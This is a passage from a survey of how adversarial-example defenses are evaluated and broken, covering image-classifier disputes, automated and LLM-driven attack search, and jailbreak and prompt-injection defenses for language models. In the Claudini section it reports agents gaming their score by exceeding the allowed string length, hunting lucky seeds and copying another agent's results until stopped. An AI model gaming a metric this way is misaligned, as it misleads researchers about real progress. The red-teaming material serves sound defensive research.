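Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized networks, at the usual budget of 8/255. Their best results combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs. They reported results without adversarial training and with a light form of it that used the one-step fast gradient sign method. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table compares their headline figures with a lower set from the same paper and with the top entries on RobustBench at the time.

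| Dataset | Adversarial training | Headline accuracy | Accuracy counted during the attacks | Top RobustBench entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 71.88% | 68.75% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 78.13% | 72.65% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 48.16% | 37.32% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 51.28% | 43.04% | 42.67% |

These results would have been remarkable, because almost all the best networks on the leaderboard had been trained adversarially, and this defense seemed to match or beat them on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

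The difference between the two accuracy columns probably comes from the defense's randomness. AutoAttack counts an image as broken once the network misclassifies it during the attacks. For the headline figure, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the attacked images back through the network, which draws new noise and may then classify some of them correctly. Either count can be defended, as in the dispute over DiffPure. The defense set three records by the headline figures but only one by AutoAttack's stricter count, and that one by less than half a percentage point. RobustBench's rules exclude random networks, so none of these figures could have become an ordinary entry.

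The CIFAR-10 results also came from only 128 test images. With a sample that small, chance can easily move the result by four points, about as much as the claimed lead of 78.13% over 73.71%.

Another pattern in the results should have prompted a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, a single network with the four-resolution input had 41.44% robust accuracy. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied CrossMax to three copies of that network saved during the last three passes of one training run, robust accuracy rose to 67.97%, an improvement they called somewhat surprising. Networks saved so close together should have very similar weaknesses, so a vote among them shouldn't remove many adversarial examples. CrossMax more likely made those examples harder for AutoAttack to find.

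Ensemble Everything Everywhere did test for gradient masking. It replaced the final ranking step of CrossMax with a plain average and found that much of the robustness remained. On a CIFAR-100 network, accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06% rather than to zero. The paper took this as a sign that CrossMax was probably not masking gradients by accident. But the test removed only one possible cause of masking. The random noise and the two subtractions were still in place, and nobody had adapted the attack to the defense.

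Their other argument was based on the images an attack produced. They let the attack change pixels by up to 128/255 and found that it altered images in ways people could understand. For example, it split a pear into two apples and gave a cloud a dark outline so that it became a snowy mountain. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model is robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. The later attacks on this defense are evidence against that hypothesis, at least in its general form.

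### The critics' bug

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published a short critique, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They argued that Ensemble Everything Everywhere masked gradients through its randomness and its way of combining predictions. They reported that adaptive attacks cut its accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

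Fort couldn't reproduce these results with new code that tracked the size of every perturbation. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how an inspection of the critics' private code repository then revealed the cause.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round produced. In each round, the code kept every pixel within 8/255 of that round's starting image instead of the original test image, as it should have. The table shows what happens to a pixel with an original brightness of 60 out of 255 when the attack brightens it as much as it can.

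| Round | Brightness at the start | Range the code allowed | Range the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 to 68 | 52 to 68 |
| 2 | 68 | 60 to 76 | 52 to 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 68 to 84 | 52 to 68 |
| 20 | 212 | 204 to 220 | 52 to 68 |

After n rounds, a pixel could be as far as

n × 8/255

from its original value, which is 160/255 after 20 rounds. Fort's measurements followed this pattern closely. The largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.54/255 after four. Fort's note also shows an image from the critics' attack with a change of about 83/255, which anyone can see.

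Because of the error, the near-zero accuracies meant little. By the sixteenth round, the limit had grown to 128/255, enough to turn any image solid gray, so no defense could have done better than guessing. Under the rule that an attack must stay within the claimed threat model, the first critique had not broken the defense.

The critics acknowledged the error. Zhang confirmed it by email on December 10, less than three weeks after the critique appeared, and Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later.

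### The corrected attack

Zhang and colleagues published a corrected evaluation in February 2025, with additional authors and a title that no longer called the defense "not robust". They admitted the bug, thanked Fort for finding it, and added a separate script that checks the size of the perturbations. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | First critique | Corrected attack |
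|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 4% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 1% | 13.6% |

The bug had exaggerated the attack's effect by about 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Within the correct budget, the attack still removed more than four fifths of the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than two thirds on CIFAR-100. The critics' main conclusion, that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated this defense's robustness, held after the correction.

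They also had evidence about why AutoAttack failed. They examined the loss surface and ran the unit test for attacks. The attack found the planted examples for about 60% of images, below the pass mark of 95%.

The corrected figures come from 100 test images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 6% to 19% for CIFAR-10 and 8% to 22% for CIFAR-100. These ranges don't overlap with the original claims, but they are consistent with some real robustness, which an ordinary network would not have at this budget. A better attack could still lower the figures.

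### Fort's remaining case

Fort's note predates the corrected results, but two of its arguments still apply to them. One is that the critics had attacked a weak version of the defense, from a notebook Fort had published as a quick demonstration. Fort ran a correctly limited adaptive attack on the stronger model from the original paper, which combines predictions from all 54 layers of its ResNet152. The model kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

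The complaint is fair, because breaking a demonstration doesn't prove that the full model is equally weak, and the critics' 13.6% should not be quoted as the accuracy of Fort's best model. But Fort concedes most of the dispute in the reply. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-100 for single self-ensembles of 46.29% without adversarial training and 47.85% with it. If the new figure is a little over 20%, Fort's own attack cut the claimed accuracy by more than half, to well below the 42.67% that led RobustBench.

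Fort called the figure preliminary and did not give the number of test images or the attack's settings. He was also testing his own defense, so outsiders might be able to lower the figure further. The result supports what Fort calls "non-trivial" robustness, but not the record that made the defense notable.

Fort also argued that some of the remaining attacks counted as successful may really have changed what the picture shows, so the model was right to change its answer. Fort drew this conclusion from a demonstration during a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024. The audience saw two images from successful attacks that stayed within 8/255. One attack had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain". Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the model's new answers.

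This objection is similar to the one based on invariance-based adversarial examples for MNIST, and it could be true of some images. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a small change may move a blurry picture from one class to another. Yahya Jabary's thesis on adversarial examples also cites experiments in which small perturbations misled people who saw an image only briefly.

But two images are far too few to show how often this happens, and Fort doesn't say how they were chosen, how many people answered, or what the audience would have called the unaltered pictures. If many people would have mistaken the original house for a road when offered the same short list, the perturbation contributed little to that answer. In the MNIST study of changed digits, by contrast, people labeled unaltered images too.

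For the argument to restore the original 47.9% on CIFAR-100, people would also have to agree with the model's labels on about 34 of every 100 test images after the corrected attack had changed them. A fair comparison would make the same allowance for adversarially trained networks, since attacks on those also tend to produce meaningful changes.

The lecture result is also in some tension with the 2024 paper, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote that their findings should make people think human vision is less likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a change of 8/255 can mislead a whole audience, human vision seems more vulnerable, unless the altered house looks like a road by any reasonable standard. Showing people a random sample of successful attacks, mixed with the unaltered originals, would help decide between these readings.

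### Another test of the defense

Meanwhile, Jabary (2025) had tested the defense separately in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, using code Fort had released. Jabary trained self-ensembles on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and noise, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and geometric patterns laid over the image. Jabary added PGD partly on Carlini's advice.

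The vote among layers did better than the last layer alone in all the difficult tests, so the idea had some benefit. But Jabary concluded that "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training, was unattainable, which contradicts the most striking part of the original claim.

Jabary had no time to test CIFAR-100 for the thesis because the model needed graphics processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, which were hard to get. That requirement may also help explain why outsiders have tested the smaller demonstration version instead of the full one. Jabary warns that the results need further evaluation. Still, relying on simple attacks is a more serious limitation when a defense survives them than when it fails, because a defense that loses its robustness to PGD won't regain it under a stronger attack.

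### What settled each dispute

Shared code was essential in both cases, helping the critic in one and the defender in the other. Carlini could find Sabre's bugs because its designers had published their evaluation code, and Fort could find the bug in his critics' code because they gave him access to it. Without that access, Fort would have known only that two implementations of an attack gave different results, and each side could have blamed the other's implementation.

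Saved adversarial examples can settle a disagreement even when nobody trusts the attack code. Carlini proposed resolving the Sabre dispute this way, but reports that Sabre's designers refused to check the saved images.

Such a check works only if both sides agree on the version of the defense. Images that fool one version of Sabre may not fool the next, even if the next has adversarial examples of its own. A randomized defense may also misclassify a saved image on one run and classify it correctly on another, so for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, both sides would have to run each image many times and agree on how to count the answers.

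The critics' bug also shows why the checking script should be separate from the attack. Their PGD code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the image at the start of that round. A check inside that code would have made the same comparison and missed the error. The script has to load the original test images itself and compare the final images with those.

The two disputes ended differently mainly because the people involved responded differently to evidence. Zhang and Tramèr accepted Fort's correction within days and replaced their numbers, and Fort accepted that the defense had some weakness to adaptive attacks. They still disagree about how robust the full model is, but a larger test could resolve this. Sabre's designers responded to each break with a new version, so the two sides never had a fixed defense to agree on.

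## Whether the search for attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all the defenses. Two reviewers of their paper disagreed and pointed to AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and had already corrected dozens of published figures. The question matters in practice because far more people propose defenses than test them, and a program could test the defenses nobody has tested yet.

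The team answered that AutoAttack's results supported their position. k-Winners-Take-All kept 19% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0% under the team's attack. Their attacks also did better on ME-Net and at least two other defenses. Five of the thirteen defenses try to detect adversarial examples, and the hard part of attacking these is finding a loss that accounts for the detector, which AutoAttack does not do. The team also could not apply AutoAttack directly to the speech-recognition defense or to one aimed at L0 changes. Most of the defenses previously tested with AutoAttack used adversarial training, which leaves the network's behavior at test time unchanged, so standard attacks usually work on them.

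These are good reasons to think AutoAttack is not enough, but they don't show that no program could be enough. The team also found that all thirteen attacks used only techniques already in the literature. If breaking a defense mostly means choosing and combining known techniques, a computer can try the combinations. Part of the gap on k-Winners-Take-All also came from too little computation, since AutoAttack did much better once Square Attack had more random restarts.

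### Searching over known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program on this idea and called it Adaptive AutoAttack. They studied earlier adaptive attacks, broke them into reusable parts, and let the program search over three kinds of choices:

- **The attack and its settings.** There are eight algorithms, including PGD, APGD and Square Attack, with options such as the number of steps and averaging over randomness with EOT.
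- **Changes to the network.** The program can remove a layer or use BPDA to replace its gradient with that of a simpler function.
- **The loss.** The options include imitating the logits of an image from another class, which had defeated several detectors.

The program uses the changed network only to produce candidate images. A candidate counts as a success only if it also fools the complete defense.

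The search begins by trying each possible change to the network with one standard attack and keeping the best change. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It runs those on 200 images and keeps four, then runs the four on 400 images and keeps one. That takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 25,600 if it ran all 64 combinations on 400 images. The search repeats the process on the images the network still classifies correctly, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

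Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack plus BPDA on 24 defended CIFAR-10 models. For ten models, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. For the others, it achieved about the same results, typically in half the time.

| Defense | L∞ budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
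| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Adversarially trained network by Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |

The detector is the best evidence that the search can be automated. Its designers' own adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 36.9%, or to 31.6% when combined with black-box attacks. The program did better with eight attacks, even though its parts lacked a key step of the designers' method.

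The result of a search can depend heavily on the time allowed. For the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, a search with the usual limit of at most three seconds per image would have missed a further drop of 46 points. The stronger attack took 38 hours on one graphics card, and someone had to decide that the longer search was worth trying. An automated search, like a human one, has no clear stopping point.

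On five leading networks from RobustBench, the program's results were all within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's. This fits the claim that adversarially trained networks rarely need an adaptive attack. But every attack the program found for them was a variation of APGD, so the results may also have agreed because its collection lacked alternatives.

The parts came from attacks that experts had already used on similar defenses, so the search benefited from hindsight. To test how much this mattered, Yao and colleagues removed the technique that had broken one k-Winners-Take-All network. The program found a substitute that reduced the network's accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% under the experts' attack. They concluded that such a program can take over the tedious trial and error, but that people still had to invent new kinds of attack.

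### GPT-4 as a programmer

A language model can write attack code that is not in any library. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, tried this with GPT-4 on AI-Guardian, a defense from the 2023 IEEE S&P conference. He chose it partly because it was "obviously insecure". In its designers' results on MNIST, one attack's success rate fell from 20% at a budget of 0.75 to less than 10% at a budget of 1.0, although a larger budget should not make an attack less successful.

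AI-Guardian keeps three things secret: a mask M that hides some pixels, a pattern Z that fills them in, and a reshuffling P of the class labels. Its network f learns to give the normal label for an ordinary image and the reshuffled label for a masked one. To classify an image x, the defended system computes

g(x) = P⁻¹( f( M · x + (1 − M) · Z ) )

The adversary has the network and can query the defended system, but doesn't know the secrets. Carlini's attack recovers them one at a time:

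1. **The mask.** Query a black image, then 784 images that each have one lit pixel. If lighting a pixel doesn't change the output, the mask hides that pixel.
2. **The reshuffling.** For each pair of classes, briefly search for one perturbation that turns images of the first class into the second. Training has made the switch to the reshuffled label unusually easy, so the easiest target gives it away.
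3. **The pattern.** Adjust a guess until a copy of the system gives the same outputs as the real one.

An ordinary gradient attack on the copy then reduced robustness from the claimed 98% to 8% at an L∞ budget of 0.25. Accuracy on the designers' official models fell to 0%, so the remaining 8% apparently consists of images on which the attack failed to produce the specific wrong answer it targeted. The designers acknowledged that the attack works.

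Carlini supplied the ideas for the attack, and GPT-4 wrote all the code, apart from simple bugs that he fixed by hand. GPT-4 implemented even his bad ideas, didn't ask for help when it was confused, and repeated mistakes he had already corrected. He was certain he could have written the code faster himself. The experiment automated the programming, but a person with years of practice still had to work out how to break the defense.

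### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break published defenses without help. Their benchmark gives each defense to an agent, meaning a language model that can run code and decide its own next steps. To find suitable defenses, they searched almost every paper posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years.

| Selection step | Papers left |
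|---|---|
| Start | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier picks papers on adversarial machine learning | about 10,000 |
| GPT-4o picks papers that may propose a defense | 1,652 |
| The researchers keep defenses that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| The researchers get the code to run | 46 |

The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, because some propose several defenses and others have more than one version of the code. Nearly four fifths of the 211 papers dropped out at the last step, mostly because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Outsiders could not easily check those papers, though Carlini and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean they are wrong.

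They added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course. These also come from the literature, but the course's creators had rewritten them to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

For each defense, the agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

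That rule is easy to apply, but breaking a defense under it doesn't necessarily refute the defense's claim. A defense that correctly reported 40% robust accuracy would count as broken even though its claim was true. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the benchmark includes some defenses that use adversarial training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

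General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses in the benchmark. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four steps, and it did better. The conference version of the benchmark, published in July 2025, also includes results for newer models (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Attacker | Version | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|---|
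| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First preprint | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | Conference | 87% | 37% |

The rise from 21% to 37% overstates the progress of individual models, because an ensemble combines several agents. Opus 4 alone broke 30%.

### Why research code was the obstacle

The four steps show where the best agent in the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 real implementations.

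| Step | Defenses on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Compute gradients through the defense | 22 |
| Make the one-step fast gradient sign method work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had begun to attack. Many defenses alter the image with complicated Python code, which the agent couldn't rewrite in a form suited to computing gradients. Someone had already removed most of that complexity from the teaching versions.

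Old software explains only part of the gap between real implementations and teaching versions. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 11 of the remaining 35 real implementations (31%), compared with 54% of the teaching versions.

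The last 11 failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The agent had gradients, but they did not lead to adversarial examples. When a defense obfuscated its gradients at the PGD step, the agent never found a way around it. Even giving the agent a published attack on the defense did not significantly improve its success rate.

These agents are long out of date. The project's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the failures came from difficulty reading messy code and using old libraries. Agents have likely become much better at these general programming skills since then, so the 37% is a poor guide to what they could do in late 2026.

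### Agents that design attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) instead asked newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to improve the attack algorithms themselves, and the targets were language models rather than image classifiers. The algorithms search for a short string of text that makes a model produce a chosen output. Each agent received more than 30 earlier methods with their results, then repeatedly wrote a new method and tested it within a fixed amount of computation.

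One test used a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The agents' best methods succeeded every time, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after conventional software had tuned its settings. The agents had developed their methods on unrelated models, so the methods were better search algorithms in general and did not depend on a flaw particular to this defense.

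Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing methods. When Opus 4.6 started with only one earlier method and internet access, its best attack was far weaker. Yao and colleagues had found something similar five years earlier, though the new agents wrote the combinations as code and did not need a person to list the options in advance. *Claudini* suggests that its setup may have held back new ideas, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test even a small change.

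The agents also gamed their score. After one ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the permitted string length and searched for lucky random seeds. Its reported score improved greatly, but the changes did not help on new targets. Another agent looked up the solutions of an agent running on the same computers and began to build on them, until the researchers stopped it.

*Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the "minimum bar" for defense evaluation and argues that a defense that fails against it has no credible claim to robustness. This is a sensible minimum, but someone still has to choose the right score, which must include actual mistakes by the complete defense. An agent told to raise the inconsistent loss that Yin and colleagues used against their class detectors could have done so very efficiently and still made the defense look strong.

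### What cheap evaluation would change

If the search for attacks could be automated, designers would have less excuse for testing only with old ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated adaptive test of ten defenses against prompt injection. A fixed set of attacks had almost never succeeded against five of them. The automated attacks succeeded more often against four of those five, but not against the fifth, Progent.

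Some designers already run such tools. In *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, the researchers took three existing attack programs and used GPT-5.4 to optimize attacks separately against each defense they compared. In *RATION* (2026), from the same month, the researchers adapted attacks only to their new defense and reused them unchanged on the competing ones. They warn that this may understate how vulnerable the competitors are. Their own defense faced the harder test, so the comparison doesn't favor it, but the comparison still can't rank the defenses reliably.

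If designers use an automated attacker during development, the final test should use a different one, because they may have fitted the defense to the first.

Reviewers could have an agent attack a defense before they accept the paper. If the attack succeeded, they could confirm this from the altered images alone, without trusting the agent. A failed attack would be much harder to interpret. If agents can't run badly written code, a defense with messy code would look more robust than one with clean code, so conferences would first have to require working code and weights. Planting known adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, could then help show whether the agent was able to attack the defense.

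Faster screening would not remove this ambiguity. Talluri reports a screening score that ranks networks much as AutoAttack does and is about 30 times faster to compute. But a score that agrees with AutoAttack may also misjudge the same defenses, including those like DUCAT.

Automated search could let leaderboards accept more kinds of defenses. Adaptive AutoAttack chooses BPDA replacements automatically, which weakens one of RobustBench's reasons for excluding networks without usable gradients. The choice of replacement affected the result for thermometer encoding, where using the identity function's gradient left 18.5% accuracy and using a small network trained to imitate the encoding left 3.7%. Scores would be comparable only if every defense faced a search with the same amount of computation, and newer agents would keep making old scores obsolete.

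A leaderboard can also report what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, ranks four leading AI models by the estimated cost of reliably getting past their safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Attacks reliably got past two models' safeguards for under $300, while none did so on the other two for less than about $14,000. Cost can distinguish between systems even when all of them can be broken. Like robust accuracy, the estimated cost is an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

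Automating the search for attacks would do little to settle the dispute over what to test, because people would still have to decide whether an altered image of a digit now shows a different digit.

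## The same disagreement over defenses for language models

Language models face attacks much like those on image classifiers. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in what the model reads. Defense papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or planted instructions that succeed. As with image classifiers, designers tend to test against existing attacks, while critics ask for attacks aimed at the defense. But several criteria that help settle arguments about image defenses work less well for text.

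### What changes when the input is text

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences. Counting changed words doesn't work, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) limited attacks on images to 32/255 per pixel but set no distance limit for text. A threat model for text instead describes what the attacker can see, which part of the input they control and how many attempts they get. Without a distance, evaluators can't check whether accuracy falls as the budget grows, and the gray-image argument has no equivalent. Proofs are also more limited. A method called erase-and-check can certify that a model refuses a harmful request even after an attacker adds a limited amount of text, but the guarantee doesn't cover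 a reworded request.

Attacks on image classifiers can be scored against labels fixed in advance, but scoring an attack on a language model requires deciding whether the model's answer is harmful. Another language model, called a judge, usually makes that decision. According to a summary in *Portrait de Leo Schwinn*, a researcher's profile from the Quebec AI institute Mila, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 labels that people had verified. It found that the judges often did little better than chance and that many attacks owed part of their measured success to the judges' mistakes. Using several judges may not help much, because each judge's accuracy dropped considerably on the answers that all the others had got wrong. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable on all of them.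 Changes in formatting or length altered some verdicts.

An unreliable judge undermines the rule that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attack makes 100 attempts at each request. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A longer attack can make a defense look weaker than it is. A critic who reports a jailbreak may also have to show that the answer was really harmful, unlike a critic with an altered image. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that unreliable judging, small datasets and inconsistent methods sometimes make it impossible to compare defenses fairly.

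Gradients are also less useful because a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient attacks on text unreliable. The best-known one, GCG, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize about 20 tokens.

This weakens the checks for gradient masking. With images, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign, but with text this can happen even on an undefended model. For text, the ranking of the two attacks is therefore weak evidence of whether a defense hides its gradients. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 88.7% of requests to an undefended Mistral model, while AutoDAN, which doesn't use gradients through the model's weights the way GCG does, succeeded on 93.4%. On an undefended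 Llama model the order reversed, with GCG at 44.5% and AutoDAN at 3.7%.

Finally, human testers often break defenses more successfully than automated attacks do. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt on 240 harmful requests. On three defenses with public weights, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. But human testing can't be repeated exactly, whereas a standard suite like AutoAttack gives every defense the same test.

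### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues extended the argument for adaptive attacks to language models in October 2025. They complained that most designers test their defenses with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attacks that use little computation. They chose twelve defenses of four types: special prompts, extra training, filters that screen inputs or outputs, and checks that rely on a secret. Like the thirteen defenses studied in 2020, these are not a random sample.

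They used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and people. For each defense, they picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. The automated search had up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The team checked successful attacks by hand, because one automated attacker had learned to raise its score without defeating the defense.

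The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, a defense that adds an optimized prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, the defense proposed by Zou and colleagues. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with the search.

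The results also depended on the model behind the defense. The table gives success rates for planted instructions in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to do office tasks.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
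| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The study's clearest evidence against fixed tests comes from GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on that model, even with no defense, so a designer who used that test could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing.

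The GPT-5 Mini results are less damaging to the defenses. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses based on prompts add no robustness, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference may be chance, since they ran the search once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers expect a larger search budget to raise the success rates. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

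On a Llama model defended by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defense should not rely on secrecy, so the 95% figure is the one that counts.

Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, but gives the search a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A large group is a stronger test than one program, but the study doesn't show that a typical expert is a stronger test than the program.

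Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading untrusted material, so the study's negative findings don't apply to them. In most of the scenarios the study chose, planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack is bound to fail. These designs are the nearest equivalent to a certified defense for language models, and they have a similar drawback in that they suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful.

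### The dispute over Circuit Breakers

Zou and colleagues wanted a defense that didn't depend on recognizing particular attacks. They trained a model to disrupt its own internal processing whenever it began to produce harmful text. The training loss has two parts:

a · max(0, cos(r, r′)) + b · ‖s − s′‖₂

Here r and r′ are the original and new models' internal representations (lists of numbers inside the network) of a harmful text, and s and s′ are their representations of a harmless text. The weights a and b change during training. Minimizing the first part removes the similarity between r and r′, so the new model can't continue the harmful text as the original would. Minimizing the second part keeps the new model's behavior on harmless text the same.

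On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the defense lowered the average success rate over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%. As in DeepSec, the average does not show the worst case. The most successful attack on the defended model changed the numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model, and the changed numbers did not have to correspond to real words. Its success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on the Llama model and from 92.1% to 15.7% on a Mistral model. Zou and colleagues called this attack unrealistically strong but also cited it as a stand-in for the worst case.

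An attack with so much freedom should rarely fail, so its low success rates were a reason to suspect the attack. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler re-evaluated the defense with three changes to the attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that the modified attack succeeded 100% of the time on both released models. The original paper's claim covered this kind of attack, so the re-evaluation counts as a break under the usual rules.

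Zou and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The version in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keeps the figures of 9.6% and 15.7% and doesn't mention the re-evaluation in its main text. Readers of only that version would still think the defense withstands the attack.

The designers could fairly answer that ordinary users send text and can't edit a model's internal numbers. That would defend a narrower claim, but the defenses also did badly in later tests with text. Li and colleagues' testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, a stronger model that combines Circuit Breakers with related methods. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate for every text attack they ran on it. But over 91% of the testers' successes on these requests, across all the defenses, took more than one turn of conversation, and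 Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single turns. The result therefore shows more clearly that the threat model was too narrow for a chatbot than that the reported figures were wrong. Nasr and colleagues later measured a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers, which is harder to dismiss because their attack used text and the same benchmark of harmful requests, HarmBench.

Another test measured a side effect of the defense, the refusal of harmless prompts. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published days after the designers released their code, reports that the share refused rose from 4% to 38.5% on one dataset. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on a different set of conversations. Both results can be right because the prompts differ, but a defense that refuses more prompts of every kind will also refuse more attacks.

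### Which component refused

A stronger attack can correct an overestimate of robustness only if the defense has the same information in the test as it would in use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, which are filters that read a request before it reaches the model. A request can fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the model refuses, and papers usually count both as the guardrail's successes.

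The two are easy to separate, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers. The team counted those messages exactly and used a judge to count the model's own refusals. They then calculated

guardrail's share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

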